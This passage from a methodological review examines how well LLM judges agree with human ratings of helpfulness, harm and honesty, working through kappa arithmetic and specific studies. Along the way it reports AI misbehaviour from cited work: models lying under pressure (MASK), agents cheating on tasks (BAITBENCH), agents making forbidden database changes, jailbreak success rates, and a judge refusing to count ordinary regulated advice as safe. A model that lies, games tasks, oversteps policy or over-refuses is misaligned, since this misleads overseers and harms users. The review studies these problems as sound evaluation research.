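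GPT-4 isn't necessarily a better judge than a person just because it agrees with human raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose nine raters in ten prefer the same answer in every pair. Two raters drawn at random then agree $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time, while a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random rater 90% of the time. A judge that agrees with a random rater 85% of the time would beat the 82% between raters but still pick the minority's answer in one pair out of sixteen.

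An agreement rate can't show whether a judge's errors favor a particular model. In the same study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than the raters did. Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to establish that GPT-4 favors its own answers. But a bias of that size can occur even with 85% agreement, and it would matter to anyone comparing GPT-4 with another model.

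### Twenty-one judges in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers, including the leading models of April 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons with human votes from MT-Bench, the only one of their three sets of answer pairs that tests agreement with human preferences. They also used 350 items labeled for objective correctness from JudgeBench (unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH) and 2,981 pairs of chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench.

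On MT-Bench, exact match (the share of verdicts that matched the human vote) ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, but Cohen's kappa ranged from only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this difference "kappa deflation". They argue that exact match includes agreement that happens by chance, so a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. When two verdicts are equally common, a match rate of $p$ gives a kappa of $2p - 1$, which is lower by $1 - p$. A match rate of 85% should therefore give a kappa of 0.70, a gap of 15 points. The table compares the gap this rule predicts with the gap in the study, averaged over the 21 judges.

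| Benchmark | Average exact match | Predicted gap, in points | Actual gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 16.9 | 38.6 |
| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 20.9 | 23.7 |
| RewardBench | 91.2% | 8.8 | 10.2 |

The rule is nearly accurate on JudgeBench and RewardBench, but it predicts less than half of the gap on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues treat MT-Bench as having three balanced labels (A, B and tie), so chance agreement is one third. That makes the mismatch larger, because an 85% match rate would then give a kappa of 0.78.

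The likeliest explanation is that the two measures cover different pairs. Exact match, by the study's definition, leaves out every pair that people called a tie. The definition of kappa has no such exclusion. To see the effect, suppose people prefer answer A in 40 pairs, answer B in 40 and neither in 20. A judge that never declares a tie picks A 50 times and B 50 times, and it matches people on 68 of the 80 pairs with a winner. Exact match is 68/80, or 85%. With the ties back in, observed agreement is 68%, chance agreement is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.40$, and

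$$\kappa = \frac{0.68 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = 0.47.$$

The 2023 figures fit this explanation. GPT-4 agreed with the raters 66% of the time when ties were counted. If chance agreement is one third, that gives a kappa of about 0.49. Correcting for chance therefore accounts for about 17 of the 38.6 points, and the human ties probably account for most of the rest.

The appropriate kappa depends on the use. If a developer only wants to pick the better of two answers, pairs on which people saw no difference can be ignored, and a kappa of 0.70 is fair for a judge with 85% agreement. Ties should count when the developer needs to know whether a change made any difference. With ties counted, people don't agree closely with each other either. The MT-Bench raters agreed 63% of the time on first turns and 67% on second turns, which gives a kappa between about 0.45 and 0.5. The 2026 judges are in roughly the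 same range, at 0.38 to 0.51.

Skewed labels raise the agreement expected by chance, though Norman and colleagues write that balanced labels do. Their appendix has an extreme example. RewardBench's standard setup always puts the better answer first, so the correct label is always A. A judge that picks A 90% of the time then scores 90%, which is also its chance score, so kappa is zero however good the judge is. They avoided this by shuffling the order of the answers.

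*ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, is a milder case. Two judges gave the same verdict on 92.8% of 9,874 checklist items. One judge passed 82% of the items and the other 88%, so they would have agreed on 74% by chance, and kappa was 0.717. If each judge had passed half the items, the same match rate would have given a kappa of 0.86.

### Rankings and repeatability

MT-Bench barely separates the 21 judges. Their kappas span 13.5 points there, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench, and thirteen of them lie between 0.430 and 0.465. The study reports no confidence intervals, but sampling error on 2,391 comparisons is roughly 0.03 in either direction for a single judge, so the order of those thirteen means little.

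This noise is one reason rankings changed so much between benchmarks. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th on MT-Bench to 5th on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th to 20th. Llama's fall is too large to be only noise, since its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. A model can evidently match people's preferences between chat answers and still be bad at telling a correct solution from a wrong one. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished in the top four on all three benchmarks.

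Two judges were highly repeatable but favored one answer position. When Qwen 3 8B judged the same MT-Bench pairs again, its agreement with itself was 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge should pick the first answer about half the time, but Qwen's share was 19 percentage points away from half. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a self-agreement of 0.988, and its share was 12.5 points away from half. All the judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so high repeatability was nearly guaranteed.

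*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models, each of which scored 300 answers three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave an answer the same score all three times in 97.3% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 92.3%. But the correlation with the average score from nine raters was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the correlations may be different for answers from modern assistants.

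Norman and colleagues recommend that researchers validating a judge should report kappa, swap the order of the answers, repeat the run at least three times and use at least two benchmarks with different kinds of labels. This is good advice, but researchers should also report whether each figure includes ties.

### Differences between tasks

Agreement varies far more across tasks than across good judges on MT-Bench. Bavaresco and colleagues ran 11 models on the 20 datasets of JUDGE-BENCH. GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 on datasets with categorical labels and a Spearman correlation of 0.50 on those with graded ratings. Leaving out the safety and toxicity datasets, some of which had a negative kappa, raises the average kappa to about 0.42.

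Good agreement with human ratings on one kind of helpfulness is weak evidence of good agreement on another. GPT-4o's highest kappa was 0.84, on a test of whether answers follow instructions. On a version of that test with wrong answers designed to look attractive, its kappa fell to 0.58, and the open model Mixtral-8x22B's fell from 0.72 to 0.20. On one collection of dialogues, GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.05, although a single human rater's agreement with the combined ratings was 0.58.

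In JUDGE-BENCH, models agreed more closely with the graded ratings of non-experts than with those of experts, and they did better on text written by people than on text written by models. Both patterns are awkward for developers, who mostly want to score model output and, in fields such as medicine, want an expert's opinion. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features. But the comparisons are between different datasets, so differences in difficulty may explain part of these patterns.

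Correlations are modest even on HelpSteer2, where people rated helpfulness directly. In *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the best existing metric reached a Kendall correlation of 0.327 on this dataset. A plain judge reached 0.259 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.334 with Qwen3-32B. The paper's own method has a language model write candidate criteria, selects the relevant ones along with existing metrics, and weights them to fit a small set of human ratings, usually fewer than 100. It reached 0.324 and 0.342 with the same two models, so it gained almost nothing over the plain judge with Qwen3-32B, the stronger model.

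The method helped more with product descriptions, for which no ready-made metric existed. With Qwen3-32B, it raised the correlation from 0.272 to 0.382. On a code-completion dataset, where the human signal was whether programmers accepted a suggestion, no method achieved a correlation above 0.16. That signal reflects what people did with the help they received, so the result is a reason for caution about relying only on ratings of how helpful an answer looks.

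Ignoring ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.33 means that the score and the raters put about two in three pairs of answers in the same order. This isn't comparable with the 85% on MT-Bench. The HelpSteer2 figure is based on pairs of answers to different prompts, including pairs whose ratings differ by a single point, while the MT-Bench figure covers only pairs of answers to the same question that have a winner.

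### Rating scales and prompts

Li and colleagues found that their students and models agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale overall, but not on the MT-Bench items, the part of the study closest to helpfulness. On those items, the intraclass correlation was 0.517 on the 0–5 scale, 0.570 on 0–10 and 0.470 on 0–100. With only 25 items, the 0–5 figure is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75, so these results don't show that any one scale is best for helpfulness.

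The low agreement on MT-Bench is partly due to the sample. On the 0–5 scale, the average student and the average model differed by 8.5% of the scale's range on MT-Bench items and by 13% on toxic and harmless statements. Yet the intraclass correlation was much lower on MT-Bench, probably because its answers were closer in quality.

Li and colleagues found stronger evidence of a scale effect when they had each model rate every item on all three scales and converted the scores to a common range. If the scale made no difference, each model should have agreed with itself almost perfectly. Average agreement was 0.949 on the toxicity statements but 0.740 on MT-Bench, and for the small model Mistral-7B it was 0.479. A judge validated on one scale therefore needs a new check before it rates open-ended answers on another.

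The evidence is mixed on whether changing the prompt improves agreement with human ratings. Chiang and Lee found a large gain from having ChatGPT write an analysis before its rating, but that gain did not generalize. Bavaresco and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and rewordings on JUDGE-BENCH, and none improved agreement systematically.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the prompt and the model together. Their tasks were rating sentiment, rating toxicity and marking answers as correct or incorrect, so the results are only indirect evidence about helpfulness. In the marking task, ten models judged 600 answers to very hard exam questions with the correct answer provided. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% across all 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. This probably overstates the judges'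 accuracy, because most of the reference labels came from the judges' own consensus.

The prompt affected the kind of error more than the number of errors. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors came from passing wrong answers. With a long prompt containing detailed instructions and examples, the share was 52.4%. The choice of model mattered even more. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, two judges that differed only in the model gave different verdicts 36.5% of the time. No model was consistently best. Across the twelve combinations of prompt and scale in the rating tasks, five different models came first on sentiment and six on toxicity.

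Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on language generation, which found that fewer than 8% of the studies using a judge had validated it against human judgment.

### Agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by changing a booking, so its helpfulness depends on what it does as well as what it writes. Researchers often validate judges of agents only by measuring how often their verdicts match human labels. *ParaAgent* (2026) uses a judge's verdicts as part of the reward for training agents. Its evidence for the judge is that the verdicts matched human labels on 89% of 100 reference runs for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for utility. If humans had labelled 89 of those runs as good quality, a judge that approved every run would also score 89% on quality.

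Agreement between two judges is no substitute for human labels. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872. The researchers then collected human labels, mostly on difficult cases. Each judge matched the human label in only 19 of 25 cases. The judges agreed in 23 of the labeled cases, but the human label differed from their verdict in five of those. The sample was deliberately hard, so these figures don't estimate the judges' overall accuracy.

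*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied 2,160 customer-service episodes from the benchmark tau2-bench. In each episode, an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change the company's database. The benchmark scores an episode by comparing the final database with the correct one. A deployed service has no answer key, so Im also had GPT-4.1-mini judge each episode from the conversation and the log of the agent's actions. This judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 92.3% of the episodes that the benchmark failed.

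To find out which was wrong, Im and a colleague independently labeled 120 episodes without seeing any automatic verdict. They agreed on whether the agent handled the task correctly in 84% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.69, and then resolved their disagreements. The agent did everything right in 55 episodes, and in 11 it made a change it should not have made, such as canceling a reservation against the airline's policy. The agreement figures below are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

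| Method | Agreement with people on the task | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing every episode | 57% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with the policy | 62% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |

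The simple rule checks only whether the task required a database change and whether one occurred. It did at least as well as any of the judges, though someone must specify in advance which requests require a change. GPT-4.1-mini did barely better than passing every episode would have. The benchmark's scoring came closest to the human labels, but it marked nine episodes as failures in which people found nothing wrong.

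The table also shows why an agreement figure needs a breakdown of the errors. GPT-4.1-mini without the policy and GPT-5.6 Sol with it have nearly the same agreement, 60% and 58%. But the first approves almost everything, so a company using it would miss wrongful cancellations. The second rejects most of the good work, so a company's staff would waste time on false alarms.

People also found compliance with the policy hard to judge. Im and the second annotator at first agreed on it in only 65% of episodes. After they clarified the criterion and judged again, agreement rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at 0.306 because both now called more episodes compliant, which raised chance agreement. No automatic method did better on this question than calling every episode compliant.

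The annotators could recognize forbidden changes because they could see the policy. Without it, they would probably have accepted some of those changes too. The judge's agreement with them would then have been higher, even though the cancellations would have been just as wrong.

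## Answer-by-answer agreement on harmlessness

Harmlessness is harder to validate than helpfulness. Harmful answers are rare in ordinary use, so a random sample of outputs contains few examples of what the score should detect. The two kinds of error also differ in severity, since a missed harm can give a user dangerous instructions, while a false alarm usually causes a needless refusal or takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. And researchers define harm in different ways, so two judges can disagree about an answer even when both have understood it.

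### Rare harm and lopsided labels

If raters label 3% of a model's outputs harmful, a program that labels every output safe agrees with them on 97% of outputs but has a kappa of 0.

A useful classifier can have a lower agreement rate than this program. Among 1,000 answers, 30 of them harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would miss 3 harmful answers and flag about 49 harmless ones. That is about 52 errors, or 95% agreement. The program makes only 30 errors, but all of them are missed harms. If one missed harm is as bad as 50 false alarms, the classifier's errors are as bad as about 200 false alarms and the program's are as bad as 1,500. The agreement rate doesn't reflect this difference because it counts both kinds of error equally.

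Kappa does put the classifier ahead, but it changes with the prevalence of harm, even when the classifier stays the same:

| Share of outputs that are harmful | Agreement | Kappa | Share of flagged answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.9% | 0.49 | 36% |
| 20% | 94.0% | 0.82 | 82% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 95% |

A scorer with a kappa of 0.85 on a balanced test set can therefore have a kappa of 0.49 in use, where most of its flags would be false alarms. Reporting the share of harmful answers caught and the share of harmless answers flagged is more informative, because these two figures still hold when the proportion of harmful answers changes, as long as the answers are of the same kind.

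Harmful replies can also be the majority. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used simulated clients to press AI mental-health counselors toward harmful replies. GPT-4o-mini rated the severity of the harm from 1 to 5, and any rating of 2 or more counted as harmful, even though a 2 means "minimal concern" in the rubric. Two experts independently labeled 100 dialogues. GPT-4o-mini agreed with one expert 87% of the time and with the other 80%. It agreed 78% of the time with a stricter standard that counted a dialogue as harmful only if both experts did. The kappas were only 0.33, 0.39 and 0.34, respectively.

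The counts behind these percentages suggest weaker agreement than the "strong alignment" Lee and colleagues describe. The first expert called 82 of 91 usable dialogues harmful, so a program that always answered "harmful" would have agreed with that expert 90% of the time, more often than the judge did. The judge labeled as harmless only four of the nine dialogues this expert considered harmless, and nine of the 23, out of 90, that the second expert did. It is fairly good at detecting harm, catching more than nine in ten of the harmful dialogues, but poor at recognizing harmless ones. This weakness matters for the study's main result, that the simulated clients drew harm from the counselors in 91% to nearly 100% of attempts.

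A second example has the opposite imbalance. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether a model's explanation accurately described the code it had written. Accuracy is a different property from harm, but inaccurate explanations were about as rare as harmful answers often are. The judge matched a human's labels on 102 of 105 responses, but kappa was 0 because it labeled every explanation accurate, including the three that the human labeled inaccurate.

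The sample was also too small to show how bad the judge was. A judge that caught half of all inaccuracies would still miss all three one time in eight. Zhang and Coston chose a second sample of 45 responses to cover unusual and difficult cases. Agreement there was slightly lower, at 43 of 45, but kappa was 0.65 because the judge no longer gave every explanation the same label.

The number of harmful examples therefore matters more than the total number of ratings. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared its automatic judges with three people on 80 samples. Each sample was scored on 20 safety principles, and the study counted these as 1,600 scores. But 20 scores of the same text are not independent, and most outputs in the study had low severity. If 3% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 80 will contain about two or three harmful ones, however many scores each receives.

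### Sampling on the judge's own verdict

If 3% of answers are harmful, a researcher has to collect about 3,300 random ratings to find 100 harmful ones. A method that needs fewer ratings is to have the judge label every answer first, then have people rate equal numbers of the answers it flagged and the answers it passed. This gives a good estimate of the judge's errors in each group. However, the overall agreement rate in this sample reflects an equal mix of flagged and passed answers, which is not the mix in the full set.

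In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests by presenting the training examples in order of difficulty, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the results. To check the judge, two of the researchers labeled 100 answers it had flagged as harmful and 100 it had passed, without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with the human labels on 93% of the answers. Of the 14 errors, 13 were harmful answers it had passed and one was a harmless answer it had flagged.

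Suppose this judge flags 5% of all outputs from some model. If the sample represents both groups, 99% of the flagged answers and 13% of the passed ones are harmful. The true share of harmful outputs is then

$$0.05 \times 0.99 + 0.95 \times 0.13 = 0.173,$$

or about 17%, more than three times the share that the judge reports. In the balanced sample, the judge caught 99 of 112 harmful answers, or 88%. In this population it would catch only 29%, because the passed answers are so much more numerous. Agreement would fall from 93% to 88% and kappa from 0.86 to 0.40.

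These results depend heavily on the 13 misses. With 100 answers, the 95% interval for the share of passed answers that are harmful runs from about 8% to 21%, which puts the true rate of harm between 12% and 25%. The sample may also not represent each group. Part of it came from models without safety training, and the answers a judge passes from those models may be riskier than the ones it passes from a model that refuses nearly everything. For a well-behaved model, the 17% estimate is probably too high.

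Kumar and colleagues argue that the missed harms make their results conservative. They reason that the standard training method produces more harmful answers, so the judge misses more harm there and understates the improvement. This holds if the judge catches the same share of harmful answers under both methods. The true gap would then be about 15 percentage points, instead of the measured 13.6 (23.5% harmful answers versus 9.9%). But if 13% of the passed answers are harmful under both methods, the true rates are about 33% and 22%, and the gap shrinks to about 12 points. To tell which estimate is closer, one would need the judge's errors for each training method separately, but the published figures pool them.

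In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) adjusted for this kind of sampling. MUSE is a platform for testing whether models that accept text, images and sound can be led into giving harmful answers. Its judge, GPT-5.2, sorts each answer into one of five categories, including full compliance with a harmful request, partial compliance and direct refusal. The researchers drew 50 answers that the judge had labelled full compliance, 50 labelled partial compliance and 40 from the other categories. They then weighted each group by how often the judge used its labels across the whole study.

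When GPT-5.2 judged whether an answer fully complied, weighting raised its agreement with the human labels from 84% to 98% and kappa from 0.61 to 0.67, because its errors were mostly among flagged answers, which are rare in use. In the curriculum-learning example, weighting lowered both figures because GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly among passed answers, which are common.

Even the weighted 98% is only about one point higher than the score that the published figures imply for a judge that never reported full compliance. Weighting also couldn't change the judge's precision, the share of its verdicts of full compliance that people confirmed, which was only 58% (29 of 50). This affects the study's success rates because every run counted as a full success ended with such a verdict. The most effective kind of adversarial prompt had a full-success rate of 75%. If the 58% holds for those successes,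 people would confirm full success in only about 43% of all runs with that kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues prefer a broader measure that also counts partial compliance as success, since most of the judge's uncertainty is about whether compliance is partial or full.

A researcher who uses the judge's verdicts to choose which answers to sample also has to have enough of the passed answers labeled. If people find no harm in 100 of them, as many as 3% of all passed answers could still be harmful. If 3% of a model's answers are harmful, the judge might be missing nearly all of them.

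### Adversarial prompts

Many studies of harmful output use adversarial prompts, which are written or computed to get past a model's safety training. These prompts produce harmful answers more often, but the answers are also stranger. In March 2026, *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported that automatic judges do little better than chance on such answers. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and sent them to four open models, both as plain requests and as several kinds of adversarial prompts. They collected 6,642 human labels of the answers, on a scale from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, with 3 or more counting as harmful. They labeled 2,370 answers themselves and hired outside annotators for the rest. A review of 90 of the outside labels found 95% agreement on whether an answer was harmful.

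Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, all from 2024, then labeled the same answers. On a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, these four judges were right 57% of the time on average according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption, compared with 50% for guessing. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and up to 58% of the time on Gemma-27B's.

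Moving the threshold would not have helped much. In random pairs of one harmful and one harmless answer from Llama, JailJudge scored the harmful answer higher 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the kind of prompt. Chance would give 50%.

This result is partly due to how the researchers chose answers to label. People labeled only answers that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because labeling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. The study therefore can't detect harm that StrongREJECT missed, and every harmless answer in it is one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged.

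The dataset contains 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports that labels become less frequent toward the harmful end of the scale. By those counts, nearly four in five of the labeled answers that StrongREJECT flagged were false alarms.

A made-up example shows how much this selection can lower measured accuracy. Take 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are harmful, and two judges that each catch 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. The first judge flags 900 harmful and 900 harmless answers, and people label only those 1,800. Suppose the two judges tend to make the same mistakes, so that the second flags 850 of the 900 harmful answers and 700 of the 900 harmless ones. The second judge then classifies $850 + 200 = 1{,}050$ of the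 1,800 labeled answers correctly, or 58%, although it classifies 90% of all 10,000 correctly.

When three of the four judges in the study were wrong about an answer, the fourth was usually wrong too. The near-chance accuracy is therefore strong evidence that these judges can't be used to check StrongREJECT's flags, but much weaker evidence about their accuracy on everything a model produces under adversarial prompts.

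StrongREJECT, HarmBench and the safety classifier WildGuard each reported close agreement with human labels in 2024. Those results can be correct too, because their test sets contain many clear cases, and a judge that recognizes plain refusals and plain instructions for harm will do well on them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* removed most of the plain refusals before testing judges. It also used different models and prompts, and accuracy varied with both.

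MUSE shows a similar contrast for WildGuard between direct requests and longer adversarial conversations. On 1,175 direct requests, most of which the models refused, WildGuard agreed with the GPT-5.2 judge 98% of the time about whether the model had fully complied, with a kappa of 0.65. On 290 answers from the longer conversations, chosen to include many borderline cases, agreement was 62% and kappa 0.28. Against human labels on 140 such answers, with partial compliance counted as harmful, agreement was 73% and kappa 0.44, well below the figures for direct requests but well above chance.

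False alarms matter more in tests of adversarial prompts than in ordinary monitoring, because these tests usually count a success if the judge flags any one of many answers. One method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one false success in 1,000 attempts. The researchers multiplied the reported success rates by the judge's precision to correct them. After this correction, the method that had looked most successful in one comparison came last.

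This correction can only lower a success rate, since nobody labeled the answers that the judge passed. The study also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before declaring success. If the judge's precision is 22% and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of five flagged answers is truly harmful is $1 - 0.78^5$, or 71%. Errors on the same request are probably related, so the real figure would be lower.

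The researchers also offer a set of 41 requests on which the judges average 70% accuracy. They selected these requests using the judges' accuracy on the same labels, so accuracy on new answers may well be lower.

### Different definitions of harm

Some of the disagreement between judges and people is about what counts as harmful. In MUSE, one kind of adversarial prompt succeeded in 29% of runs if only full compliance counted, and in 73% if partial compliance counted too. Two people who labeled the same 50 answers also didn't agree closely on which ones fully complied, with a kappa of 0.56.

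Annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was trying to comply, so they could label instructions harmful even if those instructions would fail in practice. StrongREJECT's rubric, as Wang and colleagues describe it, rates how specific and convincing an answer is. If a model tries to comply with a request for malware but gives a vague answer, the annotators might therefore label it harmful while it scores low on the rubric, even if both standards are applied correctly.

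A stronger model doesn't necessarily apply the raters' definition more faithfully. Kumar and colleagues gave four judges the same rubric and tested them on the study's 200 answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels on 93% of the answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91%, the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 on 84.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the four, on 82%.

Labels can also measure something other than what a researcher wants to measure. In the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, the preferred answer is only the safer of two, and GPT-4o-mini rated 82% of these preferred answers unsafe. In the HH-RLHF pairs that Kumar and colleagues used, it rated 87% of the rejected answers safe, since people had often rejected them as unhelpful. One of these rejected answers is a refusal to give out a senator's home address. These percentages come from an automatic judge, but they show the risk of treating "preferred"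 as "safe" and "rejected" as "harmful", since even a judge that recognized harm perfectly would score poorly against such labels.

Definitions differ most where the harm isn't obvious. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) compared six judges on answers from GPT-4o-mini. One set of 300 requests asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone. Another 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The researchers collected no human labels, so they measured only whether the judges agreed with one another.

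In English, pairs of judges agreed 74% of the time on whether an answer to the first set was safe, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04, about chance level. In the other five languages tested, raw agreement was between 75% and 79%, and alpha was also slightly below zero. Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the answers unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges mostly called them safe. If five judges called every answer safe and a sixth called every answer unsafe, 10 of the 15 pairs would always agree. Raw agreement would be 67%, even though no judge had distinguished one answer from another.

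For the second set, agreement on safety in English was 92%, with an alpha of 0.60. But GPT-4o-mini had refused many of those requests, and the judges agreed almost perfectly on which answers were refusals, with an alpha of 0.90. The better result may therefore be due more to refusals being easy to recognize than to any skill at recognizing harmful content.

Individual judges were also inconsistent about regulated advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash called one answer safe in English but its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the judge often missed the lack of a caveat in answers that stated a credit score range as fact. The judges' prompt didn't specify when a missing warning makes an answer harmful. Judges and human raters would need the same rule for this before the human labels could show which judge was right.

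## Answer-by-answer agreement on honesty

Researchers use the word "honesty" for three properties. A statement is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if it matches what the model represents as true. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that learned the wrong date for a battle can repeat that date honestly but untruthfully. If it adds that it is 90% sure, nobody can tell from that answer alone whether it is calibrated.

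| Property | What has to match | What a rater would need |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | The statement and the world | The answer and a reliable source |
| Honesty | The statement and the model's belief | The answer and evidence of what the model represents as true |
| Calibration | Stated confidence and accuracy | Many answers, each with a confidence level and a label for correctness |

A human rater who reads a single answer can therefore check only its truthfulness, and only with a source or prior knowledge. The rater can also notice how confident the answer sounds, but calibration also depends on how often answers given with that confidence are correct. A preference vote doesn't directly measure any of the three, because it records only which answer someone prefers.

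### Truthfulness

GPT-judge, the trained judge from *TruthfulQA* (2021), is a version of GPT-3. It predicted human labels with 90% to 96% accuracy on answers held back from training. Its accuracy was 90% on answers from UnifiedQA, a model with a different design and style of answer. It was 89.5% on answers written by people, but 94% of those answers were truthful, so a program that labeled them all true would have been more accurate. This result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-judge can find the occasional false answer from a mostly truthful source, which is what a judge of current models has to do.

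Newer graders usually compare responses with a reference answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, tested one such grader, M-Prometheus-14B, in six languages. Five of the researchers rated a sample of responses for correctness without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader's verdicts matched theirs 80.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60.

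This average hides errors in opposite directions. On two sets of free-text questions, the grader marked 6 to 8 percentage points fewer responses correct than the reviewers did. On multiple-choice questions it marked far too many correct, 66% compared with the reviewers' 38%. A simple program that compared the chosen letter with the answer key matched the reviewers' reading of the choice 98% of the time. The grader's error would have changed one of the study's findings, because models were 19.8 points more accurate on English questions than on Hindi ones when scored with the answer key, but only 3.8 points more accurate when scored with the grader's labels.

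The grader's strictness also depended on the language the model had to answer in. On one of the free-text sets, the grader and the reviewers marked the same share of responses correct in English and Korean, but the grader's share was 11.3 points lower in Chinese and 14 points lower in Hindi. Each language had only about 50 responses, so 14 points is a net difference of about seven responses. Still, a developer who validated this grader only in English would have seen no bias and then underestimated the model's accuracy in Hindi.

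People also differ in strictness. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions with claims that cite YouTube videos. Three judges then read each video's transcript, title and description and decided whether they supported the claim. The judges matched one annotator on 90% to 95% of about 100 claims, and another on 80% to 90% of about 100 different claims. The gap may come from the claims as well as the annotators. The two annotators agreed on 88% of the 49 claims they both rated.

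The two judges again had similar agreement rates but erred in opposite directions. Under the stricter of the two comparisons, GPT-5.2 matched the annotator on 82% of claims and Grok 4.1 Fast on 80%. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 12 claims and missed 6 unsupported ones, while Grok wrongly flagged 6 and missed 14. Across all 11,943 claims, the judges' estimates of the unsupported share ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, so judges with at least 80% agreement can differ fivefold on the figure the audit was meant to measure. Support is also only a stand-in for truth, since a claim can accurately repeat a video that is wrong.

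### What the model believes and what it says

To measure honesty, researchers need some evidence of the model's belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, get it by asking the same model twice under different conditions. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The procedure has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Its reply supplies the statement $S$.
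2. Neutral questions about the same fact, asked three times, supply the belief $B$. If the answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief.
3. A judge works out what each reply asserts about the proposition, and a program compares the results.

If $T$ is the true answer, the model lies when $S \neq B$ and is inaccurate when $B \neq T$. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. A test of factual accuracy would therefore have been a misleading measure of which models lie.

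To check the judge, Ren and colleagues labeled each of its steps by hand on 150 examples and recomputed the verdicts, which matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. The ten models in their main table lied in 43% of examples on average. If the sample had the same share of lies, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.72, which is good agreement. Because the check pooled all the models, it can't show whether the judge makes more mistakes on some of them. The gap between GPT-4o (44.5% lies) and DeepSeek-R1 (42.9%) is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o lies more.

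The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples in which a model lies, so a model can also raise its score by dodging the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples and so scored 73.4%, but no model in the comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples.

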